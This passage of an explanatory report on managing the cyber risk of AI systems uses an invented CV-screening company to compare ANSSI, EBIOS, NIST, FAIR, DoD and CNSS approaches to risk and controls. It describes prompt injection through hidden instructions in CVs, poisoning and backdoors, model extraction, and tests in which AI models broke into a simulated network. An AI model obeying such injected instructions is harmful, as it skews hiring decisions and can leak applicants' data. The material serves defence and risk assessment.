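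| Searches the web for candidates and decides alone whom to reject | Unfair rejections on a large scale, and leaks through any website | Separate machine; approval for each new website; live monitoring; a person reviews rejections |

The first version is easy to isolate because the company already runs the model itself. In the third, the controls remove most of the autonomy that made the design attractive, so the company may reasonably conclude that it should not build this version. The NCSC had taken the same position in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, advising that an agent is not ready for deployment if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

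The August advice is provisional, and the NCSC is working with partners on formal guidance to replace it. The levels describe how strong a control is, but the company still has to make the hardest judgement, which is how likely a CV is to contain injected instructions, how much harm they would do, and how much of that risk it will accept.

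## Risk analysis in the French cyber agency's study of AI

The CV company needs a risk analysis to decide how tightly to restrict its screener. This is a structured estimate of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The company could start with *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, prepared for an AI summit in Paris that February. Agencies from 18 other countries signed it, including Germany, India, South Korea and the UK, but not the US.

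### What the study covers

The study covers attacks on AI systems. It leaves out the use of AI for attack or defence, apart from a brief warning that AI already helps attackers with phishing and malicious code. ANSSI and its partners start from the premise that an AI system faces the same threats as any other information system, and that existing security practice remains widely effective against them. They look at the whole system instead of the model alone. They also divide its supply chain into three parts (computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data) because their suppliers may differ greatly in how well they protect themselves.

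ANSSI sorts the attacks specific to AI into poisoning, evasion and extraction. Extraction means recovering confidential information, such as weights or training records, from a finished model. The study then describes five main risk scenarios, which could apply to the CV screener like this:

| ANSSI's scenario | Example for the CV screener |
|---|---|
| Compromise of the hosting and management infrastructure | An intruder logs into the training server with a leaked password and copies the CVs and the weights |
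| Supply chain attack | A malicious version of a code library steals the company's cloud credentials |
| Spread through connections to other systems | Hidden instructions in a CV make a screener with access to email send data to a stranger |
| Human and organisational failures | A recruiter pastes CVs into a public chatbot that the company never approved |
| Malfunction in the system's responses | Somebody plants false ratings in the training records |

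The first two could happen to any company that runs software, and they resemble what happened to users of Ray and LiteLLM.

Several factors raise the risk. Most AI systems are opaque, so investigators struggle to find the cause of a bad output or even to recognise an incident. Each connection to another system gives an attacker another route, and the danger is greatest where the other system controls industrial equipment. Automation makes errors more serious, particularly when staff trust the system too much to notice odd behaviour. In the long term, an organisation may lose the ability to do the work without AI. If the CV company dismissed most of its recruiters, those who remained could not read several thousand CVs a month when the screener failed.

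ANSSI recommends that an organisation first assess how sensitive the intended use is, and choose a system whose complexity, security and explainability suit it. The organisation should then base the system's autonomy on the risk analysis, the business need and how critical its actions are, with human approval where necessary. ANSSI also recommends mapping the supply chain, removing connections that the use doesn't require, monitoring the system and training staff, including executives. A checklist adds more specific measures, such as multi-factor login for administrators, integrity checks on model files and a way to keep working without the AI.

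The study contains almost no estimates of likelihood. ANSSI calls a compromise of the hosting infrastructure plausible, and judges that poisoning a training database takes significant effort because developers are getting better at resisting it. But Carlini and colleagues had already shown that poisoning can be cheap, and Souly and colleagues later showed that a simple backdoor needs few poisoned documents. Harder backdoors took far more documents, so ANSSI may still be right about some attacks. However, "significant effort" is too vague for anyone to work out how much the new evidence should change ANSSI's judgement.

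### ANSSI's own method

For a particular organisation, ANSSI has a more detailed method called EBIOS Risk Manager, which it published in 2018 with an association of practitioners. Managers, technical staff and security specialists work through five workshops. The CV company's might go like this:

1. **Scope and security baseline.** The company lists what it has to protect and the events it fears, and rates the severity of each, usually on four levels from minor to critical. Theft of every CV might be critical. It also checks which ordinary security rules it already follows.
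2. **Risk origins.** It pairs possible attackers with their aims and keeps the most relevant pairs, judging by motivation and resources. A coaching agency might want its clients interviewed, and a criminal group might want personal data to sell.
3. **Strategic scenarios.** It rates the suppliers and partners through which an attacker might come, then sketches routes from each attacker to the aim.
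4. **Operational scenarios.** It breaks each route into technical steps, from gathering information and getting in to finding the target and exploiting it, and rates how likely the whole sequence is.
5. **Risk treatment.** It places the scenarios on a grid of severity and likelihood, chooses controls, and records the residual risk and how it will monitor it.

In the third workshop, the company scores each partner from 1 to 4 on four questions and combines the answers:

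threat level = (dependency × access) / (security maturity × trust)

Suppose a company's cloud provider scores 4 for dependency, 3 for access, 4 for maturity and 3 for trust, which gives (4 × 3)/(4 × 3) = 1. A small recruitment agency that uploads CVs scores 2, 3, 1 and 2, which gives (2 × 3)/(1 × 2) = 3. The company depends much less on the agency but should look at it first, because its result is higher. The individual scores are opinions, and the formula does not make them more accurate.

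EBIOS uses the baseline to handle accidents and ordinary attacks, and keeps the scenarios for deliberate, targeted attacks. This saves a lot of work because the company doesn't need a scenario to justify, for example, putting a password on a dashboard.

ANSSI's AI study never mentions EBIOS and follows it only in outline. It defines a scope, builds on ordinary practice and the 2023 international guidelines, describes scenarios that involve suppliers and connected systems, and ends with measures. It mostly refers to "malicious actors" without giving them particular aims, and it doesn't break the attacks into steps, rate their severity or likelihood, or estimate residual risk. A study for every kind of organisation could hardly give such ratings, since the same fault might delay a hiring round in one place and stop a power station in another. ANSSI therefore asks each organisation to do its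 own risk analysis, covering the effects of an AI failure on the whole organisation. The CV company can use the five scenarios in its workshops but has to supply all the ratings itself.

### NIST's tables and the faults of risk matrices

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30, provides scales for such ratings. The analyst estimates how likely an attack or accident is to occur and, separately, how likely it is to do harm if it does. One table combines the two into an overall likelihood. Another table, a risk matrix, combines that likelihood with the impact to give a level of risk:

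| Overall likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| High | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

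A risk matrix gives each risk a one-word rating, which a manager can read at a glance. Matrices are popular because they are quick to use and need little data. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that they can mislead, and even give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

NIST's table can give a lower rating to a risk with ten times the average loss, as two invented accidents at the CV company show. A server fault occurs twice a year, has a 50% chance of disrupting a hiring round and costs €20,000 when it does, so the average loss is €20,000 a year. A configuration mistake exposes the applicants' files once every two years, with a 50% chance that somebody finds them and a cost of €800,000 if that happens, so the average loss is €200,000 a year. NIST's scale for accidents rates one to ten occurrences a year as moderate, and fewer than one a year but more than one a decade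 as low. If the company rates losses of €10,000 to €100,000 as moderate and larger losses up to €1 million as high, the server fault is a moderate risk and the exposed files are a low one.

The ratings are also coarse. On NIST's 100-point version of the scales, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so two analysts can disagree widely about a likelihood and still give it the same rating. If nobody has defined the ratings, analysts can also agree about a likelihood and rate it differently. The ratings can't be added up either, so a manager can't tell whether six low risks together deserve more money than one moderate risk.

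NIST lets organisations change the scales, and narrower bands would reduce some of these errors. EBIOS has the same weakness because it also ends with a grid of severity and likelihood, but its scenarios record the reasoning behind each rating.

### What FAIR adds

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, expresses risk as money lost over a period, usually a year. The Open Group, an industry standards body, publishes a version of it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

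annual loss = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × loss per success

Analysts can break these factors down further. The chance of success depends on the attacker's capability and the strength of the controls. The loss includes direct costs, such as staff time, and later ones, such as fines and lost customers.

The analyst enters a range and a most likely value for each factor, instead of a single number. A computer then picks a value from each range, works out the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The output is a spread of possible annual losses, which might show an average of €100,000 and a 5% chance of losing more than €400,000.

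The spread matters because very different risks can have the same average. Five losses of €20,000 every year cost €100,000 a year, and a 2% chance each year of losing €5 million costs the same on average. The company could budget for the small losses, but the large one might bankrupt it.

FAIR's results, unlike a matrix's, can be compared directly with the price of a control. But they look precise even when the inputs are guesses, and running the simulation more times doesn't correct a bad guess.

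### A calculation for the CV screener

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 50 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs, 10% of these attacks succeed, and each success costs the company €20,000, perhaps because it hires someone it soon has to replace:

50 × 0.10 × €20,000 = €100,000 a year

A filter that costs €30,000 a year would cut the success rate from 10% to 2%. The annual loss would fall by €80,000 to €20,000, leaving the company €50,000 better off after paying for the filter.

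If the original success rate is *p*, the saving is

50 × p × €20,000 × 0.8 = €800,000 × p

The saving equals the cost of the filter when *p* is 30,000/800,000, or 3.75%. Below that rate the filter costs more than it saves.

| Success rate without the filter | Annual loss without it | Saving from the filter | Net gain after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €10,000 | €8,000 | −€22,000 |
| 3.75% | €37,500 | €30,000 | €0 |
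| 10% | €100,000 | €80,000 | €50,000 |
| 20% | €200,000 | €160,000 | €130,000 |

The company probably knows what the filter costs and can estimate the cost of a bad hire from its own accounts. It knows much less about how often attacks succeed, and the decision depends on that rate. Published tests don't give the rate for the company's own model, and their results would lead to different decisions. OpenAI's average rates for attacks hidden in material that GPT-5.6 processed ran from 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the version. At 2.94% the company would lose about €6,500 a year by using the filter, and at 3.77% it would gain €160. Anthropic reported a rate of 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without extra safeguards, and at that rate the filter would be well worth buying.

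NIST's tables are less sensitive to the success rate, which is a drawback here. An attack during the year is almost certain, and a 10% chance of harm counts as low if the company reads the 100-point scale as percentages. Together these give a moderate likelihood, which combines with a moderate impact to give a moderate risk. The rating is the same for every success rate from 5% to 20%, although the annual loss rises from €50,000 to €200,000. If the filter cost €60,000, it would break even at a success rate of 7.5%, so the rating would be moderate whether or not the filter was worth buying.

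### Why AI makes likelihoods hard to estimate

Organisations have a fair amount of experience with ordinary attacks. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) summarises the NCSC's latest annual review, which counted 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed the agency's support. For large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a flaw in a remote-access service. The CV company can use these numbers to decide where to look, but not to work out its own chance of an attack.

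For attacks on the AI itself, the surveys so far rest on a handful of cases, and successful attacks may leave no trace. If a line hidden in a job application raises its score, the applicant has no reason to report it and the recruiter sees only the high score. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found a related gap in that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI systems used for security work attack or defend. Several of the experts consulted for the report named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge.

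Unlike floods, attackers also react to controls. In a speech reported by RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described cyber security as a contest with no spectators. A success rate measured before the company installs its filter may not last, because applicants can test new wording and share whatever works. Sharing also makes attacks succeed or fail together. With 50 attacks a year, a 10% success rate could mean five successes every year, or none for nine years and 50 in the tenth, when a phrase that works spreads online. The average loss is €100,000 a year either way, but in the second case the company loses €1 million in a single year.

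The target changes too. When the company retrains or replaces its model, the old success rate no longer applies, so the company has to measure the rate again.

Attackers now use AI themselves. The NCSC's late 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, uses classified intelligence and industry, academic and public sources to examine current trends and project the threat to 2028. In 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of intrusions more effective and efficient, and so make intrusions more frequent and intense. According to The Next Web, the agency now thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028.

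These phrases are more exact than the words in most matrices. The NCSC's assessments use a government scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. But the forecast is about whether such an attack will happen somewhere in the country's infrastructure, so it could be correct even if any one recruitment company had only a tiny chance of being attacked.

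Tests of AI models show how quickly a risk estimate can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting any weakness in it, and had three models attack it with their cyber safeguards off. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all twelve, at a median cost of $168 per success. OpenAI released all three between July and November 2026, so an estimate based on GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer would have been badly wrong by the autumn.

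The test had no defenders watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, so it doesn't show that AI can break into any well-run company. The NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK business networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December 2026, Peter Haigh wrote that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC advises treating any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That would include ANSSI's study, although its scenarios should stay useful for longer than its few remarks about likelihood.

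For the CV company, attackers' use of AI mainly affects ordinary break-ins. GAO describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor login. Applicants can also use AI to write hidden instructions and test them on a copy of a public model. If that doubled attacks to 100 a year, the filter would pay for itself at a success rate of about 1.9%.

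### Whether rough estimates can still rank the options

Supporters of risk analysis can reply that the company only has to choose between options, which it can do without an exact likelihood, and that a range or a few scenarios may be enough.

Suppose the company could also have a recruiter read each high-scoring CV before inviting the applicant. This would cost €5,000 a year in extra time and catch 40% of the attacks that got through, whether or not there was a filter. With the same 50 attacks and €20,000 losses, the best choice depends on the success rate:

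| Success rate | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25% | Neither measure |
| 1.25% to 6.25% | The recruiter's reading alone |
| Above 6.25% | Both measures |

If the company is confident that the rate lies between 2% and 6%, it can choose the reading alone without a more exact figure. If its range is 2% to 15%, it knows that the reading is worthwhile but can't decide about the filter. The reply is therefore right when the whole range falls within one row of the table. FAIR is useful here because it makes the company state its range, while a matrix could hide the fact that the range crosses a boundary.

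The ranking also assumes that the filter stops 80% of attacks, which may not last once applicants adapt to it. If the filter stopped only 20%, adding it to the recruiter's reading would be worthwhile only if the attack's success rate were above 25%. The company therefore needs a range for each control's effectiveness as well as for the attack's success rate. The recruiter's reading may be less affected by changes in the attack, because a recruiter who asks whether the candidate is qualified doesn't need to recognise the attacker's wording.

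Another limit of scenarios is that they rank only the options somebody thought of. A company that studied only prompt injection would not have considered pinning its software packages to specific versions, the measure that protected many LiteLLM users. EBIOS partly addresses this by requiring a baseline before any scenarios. ANSSI's five scenarios also help because they make the company look beyond the model.

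Rough estimates can support many decisions about AI, provided the analyst reports the value at which the best choice would change. Telling a manager "The filter is worth buying if more than 6.25% of attacks succeed, and we think the rate is between 2% and 15%" is more useful than describing the risk as "€100,000 a year" or "moderate".

### From the estimate to the strength of controls and the depth of evidence

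The company shouldn't spend more on preventing hidden instructions than the €100,000 a year it expects to lose to them. If the screener could also send emails, a successful attack might leak applicants' data and cost €200,000 instead of €20,000. The annual loss would then rise to €1 million, and the filter would pay for itself at any success rate above 0.375%. Removing the screener's access to email would probably be cheaper, which is why ANSSI advises matching autonomy to risk.

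Evidence also costs money, and the company can estimate how much it is worth. In the version without email, leaving out the recruiter's reading, assume that success rates of 1%, 3% and 10% seem equally likely. Buying the filter would then lose €22,000, lose €6,000 or gain €50,000 respectively, an average gain of about €7,300. If a perfect test revealed the rate first, the company would buy the filter only at 10%, and its average gain would rise to about €16,700. The test is therefore worth at most about €9,300 in the first year, so a tester charging €5,000 might be good value but one charging €20,000 would not.

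In the version with email, the filter pays for itself at all three rates, so measuring the rate more precisely wouldn't change the decision, and the test is worth nothing for that purpose. Evidence that the filter works is much more valuable than in the version without email. At a 10% success rate, a filter that stops 20% of attacks instead of the promised 80% leaves the company with an extra €60,000 of losses a year without email and an extra €600,000 with it. A supplier's own test report might be enough for the smaller loss, but the larger one gives the company good reason to pay an outside team to attack the filter repeatedly and adapt to it.

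The estimates also need a review date. ANSSI recommends a process for anticipating major changes in technology. Given the Zero Energy results, a yearly review looks too infrequent. The company could repeat the analysis whenever it changes the model, gives it new access or learns of a new kind of attack.

These sums count only the company's own losses. A qualified applicant who misses an interview because someone else cheated is also harmed, but that costs the company money only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity. SP 800-30 includes harm to individuals in its impact ratings, and an EBIOS team can do the same when it rates severity. Because the money estimate leaves out most of this harm, there is good reason to keep a severity rating beside it, and to let harm to applicants raise the required protection even when accepting the risk would save the company money.

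## Choosing controls with the NIST overlay and the US defence guide

US federal agencies can start choosing controls without estimating how likely an attack is. They rate how much harm a security failure would do, look up the set of controls that matches the rating, and then adjust the set to fit the system's threats, uses and costs. This suits AI systems because the harm is usually easier to judge than the likelihood. Agencies have to follow the procedure for most federal systems, and any company may use it.

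### From harm to a set of controls

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Rate the harm.** The agency lists the types of information in the system. For each type, it rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, using the scale in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm.
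2. **Take the highest rating.** For each of the three properties, the system gets the highest rating of any information it holds. The highest of those three ratings becomes the impact level of the whole system.
3. **Select the baseline.** The agency looks up the baseline for that impact level in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, known as SP 800-53B. The controls come from NIST's larger catalogue, SP 800-53.
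4. **Tailor the baseline.** The agency removes, adds or adjusts controls and records its reasons.

| Impact level | Harm to people | Controls in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor | 149 |
| Moderate | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries | 287 |
| High | Deaths or serious, life-threatening injuries | 370 |

The counts come from cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* and include enhancements, which are extra requirements added to a basic control and marked by a number in brackets. For example, SC-07 covers protecting a system's boundary, and SC-07(10) adds a requirement to stop people taking data out through it. NIST also has a privacy baseline of 96 controls, some of which are in the security baselines too.

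FIPS 199 also considers financial loss, damage to assets and the organisation's ability to do its work, but harm to people makes the most difference in the two examples below.

### Rating two AI systems

The CV company might rate its screener like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs and contact details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Training records and model weights | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
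| Scores and summaries | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

A leak of thousands of home addresses could do significant harm to the applicants, and altered scores or training records could keep qualified people from getting a job. An outage would only delay a hiring round, because recruiters could read the most urgent CVs themselves. The highest rating is moderate, so the company starts with 287 controls. FIPS 199 ratings take harm to individuals into account. If the company had counted only its own losses, it might have rated integrity as low.

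Suppose a factory uses a model to predict which of its presses will break down. The model reads temperature and vibration sensors, and the system orders repairs automatically. If somebody alters the readings so that a worn press looks healthy, the press could fail and kill its operator, so integrity is rated high. Availability might be rated moderate, because technicians could return to fixed inspections if the model stopped working.

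The factory could raise its system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate, even though the sensor readings are hardly secret, because someone who stole the model weights could use a copy to find false readings that fool the model. NIST gives a similar example of a control system at a power plant. The plant's sensor data needs no confidentiality, but its managers raise the system's rating from low to moderate because disclosing system-level information could cause harm.

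The factory's ratings are therefore moderate, high and moderate. Its impact level is high, so it starts with 370 controls, 83 more than the CV company. Both systems use a model to make predictions, and the difference comes entirely from the consequences of a wrong prediction.

The boundary between moderate and high is fairly crude. A press that could break an operator's arm but not endanger anyone's life would rate only moderate for harm to people. The rating also depends on the safeguards around the model. If technicians inspect every press each week whatever the model predicts, a false reading might only delay a repair, and the factory could reasonably argue for a moderate rating.

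### Adjusting the baseline

NIST uses a single impact level because a failure in confidentiality, integrity or availability usually affects the other two. The drawback is that an organisation may get strong controls for a property that doesn't need them. For instance, the CV screener's moderate baseline includes a backup site, although the impact of losing availability is low.

NIST therefore allows an organisation to weaken or remove some of these controls. It lists 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability, 10 that support only confidentiality and 7 that support only integrity. The CV company could drop the second site if its risk analysis supports the decision and the change doesn't weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

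The other kinds of tailoring would also be useful to the CV company:

- **Inheriting controls.** Several systems can share one control, such as the company's existing login service. NIST calls these common controls.
- **Checking whether a control applies.** Rules for wireless connections don't matter to a server that has none.
- **Substituting a control.** A company with two engineers may struggle to separate their duties, so it could review the logs more often instead. It has to explain why the substitute gives comparable protection.
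- **Setting values.** Many controls leave a blank for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it scans for vulnerabilities.
- **Adding controls.** The baselines don't fully address insiders or advanced attackers who stay in a system for a long time. The company would have to add controls against a recruiter who takes money to falsify ratings.

Organisations have to account for every control in the baseline, and a responsible official approves the reasons for removing any of them, including expensive ones. NIST assumes that an organisation has the staff and money to apply the baseline, but acknowledges that small businesses may not.

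An overlay is a ready-made set of these adjustments for one kind of system, which saves each organisation from repeating the same work. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, publishes its own versions of the baselines. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 156 controls for the low baseline, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. The moderate baseline has 36 more controls than NIST's general version.

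### NIST's outline for predictive AI

NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the first, which covers organisations that use predictive AI or train it further on their own data. NIST (2026) applies the outline to two cases that closely match the examples above:

| | Predictive maintenance | Candidate recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The organisation's own sensor data | CVs from the public |
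| Output | Predicted failures and automatic work orders | Predicted success of candidates and a first screening |
| Later training | Uses the maintenance that machines actually needed | Uses the results of interviews and hires |

Both cases include models on the organisation's own machines and models that a supplier hosts. The type of input affects who can attack. An outsider would usually have to reach the factory's sensors or network to feed false data to the maintenance model, but anyone can submit a CV. If the company hires the applicant, the CV may also become training data.

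NIST developed the overlay in three steps. It matched the attacks on AI in its 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, identified the controls that organisations should already have, and tailored the selected controls to the use cases. For the second step, NIST assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact level and that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline.

That assumption keeps the overlay short, but it doesn't always hold. A maintenance system that could get someone killed has a high impact level, so the factory would need the high baseline before it added the AI overlay. A small recruitment company may have the assumed impact level but have only a fraction of the 287 controls in place. If it followed the overlay alone, it could test its model for subtle attacks while leaving old staff accounts open. NIST has asked for alternatives and plans to revisit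 the assumption.

The outline gives sample text for 11 controls and enhancements, and proposes another 48 by name. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six are additions to it. All 11 samples add an explanation of how to apply the requirement to AI, and one also fills in a value, but none changes the requirement's wording. NIST's draft therefore mostly extends existing controls to new parts of the system rather than creating new kinds of control.

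### Three familiar controls and two additions

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Attacks NIST links to it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Poisoning of data and models |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Poisoning of data and models |
| RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Poisoning of data and models |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | No | Data poisoning, evasion and supply chain attacks |
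| SC-07(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Copying the model and inferring facts about its training data |

**AC-06** already limits people and programs to the access they need. NIST extends it to models and the automated processes that train, run and monitor them. Each should have its own identity, with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. In the CV company, the training process could read past applications and write a new model file. The process that scores new CVs could read that file but not the past applications. Separate accounts for services are an old idea, so the overlay mainly adds a list of AI processes that need them. NIST also expects these permissions to change as a model moves from training to use.

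**CM-02** requires an organisation to keep an approved record of how its system is set up. NIST adds the model, the machine-learning libraries, the computing environment and the settings for data and training to this record. The CV company's record would include the model file's hash, the version of the training records and the scoring prompt. The company could detect a replaced model by comparing it with the record. The control is harder to apply to a model that learns continuously, because each update changes the approved setup. The company could avoid this by training a new version after each hiring round and approving it before use.

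**RA-05** is the only sample control for which NIST fills in a value. An organisation should scan when it first deploys the system, after any significant change to the model or its training process, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Under an ordinary monthly schedule, a new model could run for weeks before a scan. NIST also says scans should cover machine-learning libraries and model files. Scanners can't detect learned behaviour, so RA-05 does less against poisoning than the table suggests. It helps most against attackers who get in through a flawed library and then alter the data or model.

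Under **SA-11(02)**, developers work out how someone could attack the system and look for weaknesses that would allow it. For AI, NIST wants them to keep this analysis current from development to deployment, and to track weaknesses in the model, the datasets and the tools that produced them. The CV company might ask who could influence its hiring records, and so think of the coaching agency before it trains the model. NIST assumes that in-house developers and outside suppliers use consistent methods. The company can require this analysis from a supplier by contract, but it downloaded its model from a publisher that may have no obligation to it.

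**SC-07(10)** changes the most. Exfiltration usually means copying files and sending them out through the network, and a firewall can block many of the routes. NIST extends the control to information that leaves through ordinary use of the model. An attacker could submit thousands of inputs, record the outputs and train a copy of the model on them, or choose inputs that reveal details of the training data. A firewall couldn't distinguish these requests from legitimate ones. NIST recommends testing whether an attacker can extract such information, with more frequent tests for sensitive data and critical systems. The draft doesn't explain how to prevent these leaks, but the CV company could limit the number of requests from each account and hide scores from applicants.

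NIST applies SC-07(10) to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because it says exfiltration may do less harm during training and ordinary IT methods may prevent it. The attacks on Ray clusters are a good reason to include training, because an intruder on a training server can copy the records and weights directly.

Other parts of the mapping also look unfinished. NIST links SC-05(03), which monitors for attempts to overload a system, only to the copying of models. Heavy use can be a sign of copying, but the mapping omits the overload attacks that the control normally addresses. None of the 11 samples gives separate advice for the maintenance and recruitment cases, although NIST plans to include considerations for public and private data.

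### Why looking for commands works poorly on language

The sample for SI-03(08), an enhancement for detecting unauthorised commands, has a more basic problem. NIST recommends that software check incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". Even a command that can't run may be worth detecting, because an attacker could learn something from how the system responds.

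This is reasonable advice for the maintenance model. Its software can require every temperature to be a number between, for example, −40 and 200, so it rejects a command without having to recognise it as one. The check protects the programs around the model, but an attacker can still make the model produce a wrong result by sending a false number within the range. If a bearing is at 93 degrees and the attacker reports 71, the software accepts the reading. To detect this, the factory would have to compare the reading with other sensors or inspect the bearing.

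Inputs are harder to check in recruitment, even with a purely predictive model. If the model receives only fixed fields, such as years of experience and a code for each qualification, the software can check those as easily as temperatures. But something has to extract the fields from a CV, and a database administrator's CV may legitimately contain SQL commands. A filter that rejects commands could therefore reject some of the best-qualified applicants.

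The comparison fails for a language model because it can follow instructions in ordinary English. "Treat my overseas degree as meeting the requirement" contains no system command, and the words alone don't show whether it is an honest request in a covering letter or an attempt to control the score. Even for databases, detecting suspicious input was always a weaker defence than the parameterised query, which has no equivalent for language models.

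NIST wrote this sample for predictive AI and plans a separate volume on generative AI. The CV company would need both, because its language model produces a predicted score and a written summary. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays. For the generative volume, fixed checks on the actions a model requests would make more sense than looking for commands in its input.

### How the Defense Department approves an AI system

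NIST's outline helps an organisation choose controls, but somebody still has to decide whether the finished system is safe enough to use. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) explains how it makes that decision in the July 2025 version of its guide to managing the cyber security risks of AI. DoD applies its existing approval process to AI and divides each system into an infrastructure layer and a model.

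The infrastructure layer includes the servers, networks and software that host the model. It needs formal permission to operate, which covers everything inside a defined authorisation boundary. The model doesn't need its own permission, but its developers assess it separately and add the evidence to the infrastructure's file. This evidence includes test results, scan results and a record of where the model came from and how they trained it. Connections to systems outside the boundary need a written agreement, partly so that network defenders don't mistake the AI system's activity for an attack.

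For the CV screener, the boundary might enclose the upload page, the scoring server, the training server and the applicant database, but not the company's email service. If the company later let the screener send emails, it would have to assess the new connection before switching it on.

The model can inherit controls from the infrastructure. If the server already encrypts its disks and records every login, the model's developers don't have to build those controls again. DoD wants the developers to see the vulnerabilities others have found in the infrastructure, so they know what protection the model really gets. NIST similarly expects the provider of a shared control to supply current test results, and each system's owner to judge whether the control is strong enough. A cloud customer may not be able to judge this, for instance if the provider won't disclose whether error correction is on.

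When a system departs from its baseline, its owner records the difference in the security plan. If the difference leaves a risk that nobody has reduced, the owner also enters it in an action plan and tracks it until someone closes it. The CV company's records might look like this:

| Gap | What the company records | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No second site for the screener | Availability is low, and recruiters can read urgent CVs | The company reviews the decision if it comes to depend more on the screener |
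| The model's publisher won't share its threat analysis | The company has run its own tests, which could miss a backdoor | It repeats the tests when it changes the model, and looks for a more open supplier |
| A library has a critical flaw, but the update changes some scores | The company has blocked outside connections to the server | It retests the model and installs the update by 30 June |

As the last row shows, DoD requires the AI team to retest the model after administrators fix a serious flaw in the infrastructure, because the fix may have affected the model. Ordinary software has this complication to a lesser degree.

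A senior person called the authorising official reads the file and decides whether to accept the residual risk. If the team can't fix a serious flaw before deployment, the official can refuse permission, or allow deployment and justify that decision in the action plan. The official isn't responsible for how well the model performs, but should take its performance into account. DoD recognises that no single standard of evidence is enough for every model, so it expects developers to agree with the official in advance on what they must prove at each stage.

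Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorisation, but a change in the level of risk should. Teams also have to decide before deployment what would make them retrain the model, and review whether its outputs call for a different impact rating. A screener that began by suggesting a reading order and now rejects people automatically would warrant such a review, even if its software hadn't changed.

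A private company can copy most of this by naming one executive to sign the file. That person shouldn't be the manager whose bonus depends on launching the screener. This makes someone answerable for the risk, but it gives no say to the applicants, who would bear much of the harm.

### Separate ratings or one overall level

DoD follows *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2022), from the US government's Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), instead of using NIST's single impact level. Since October 2023, DoD has required its organisations to choose controls this way even for systems that don't involve national security.

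Under CNSSI 1253, the agency keeps the separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and selects controls for each. The two examples come out differently:

| System | Ratings, in that order | NIST's rule | CNSS's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screener | Moderate, moderate, low | Moderate baseline | Moderate controls for confidentiality and integrity, low for availability |
| Predictive maintenance | Moderate, high, moderate | High baseline | High controls for integrity, moderate for the rest |

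CNSS prefers separate ratings because they match controls to needs more precisely and leave less tailoring to do afterwards. The CV company wouldn't have to justify leaving out a second site, because the low controls for availability don't include one. But the defence baselines also include a minimum level of protection against insider threats and advanced attackers, which NIST leaves organisations to add. CNSS assumes that there are insider threats in the organisation, and that advanced attackers are targeting its systems and may already be inside.

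NIST's argument that the three properties depend on each other is particularly strong for AI. Someone who steals the factory's weights breaches confidentiality, and can then use the weights to prepare an attack on integrity. If the factory had rated confidentiality only by its sensor readings, which aren't sensitive, CNSS's rule would have given the weights weak protection. NIST's rule would have protected them despite that mistake, but would also have required some controls the factory didn't need. Separate ratings therefore suit an organisation that rates its weights as carefully as its data, but a single level is safer if the organisation might overlook the weights.

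### What the 2026 defence act required

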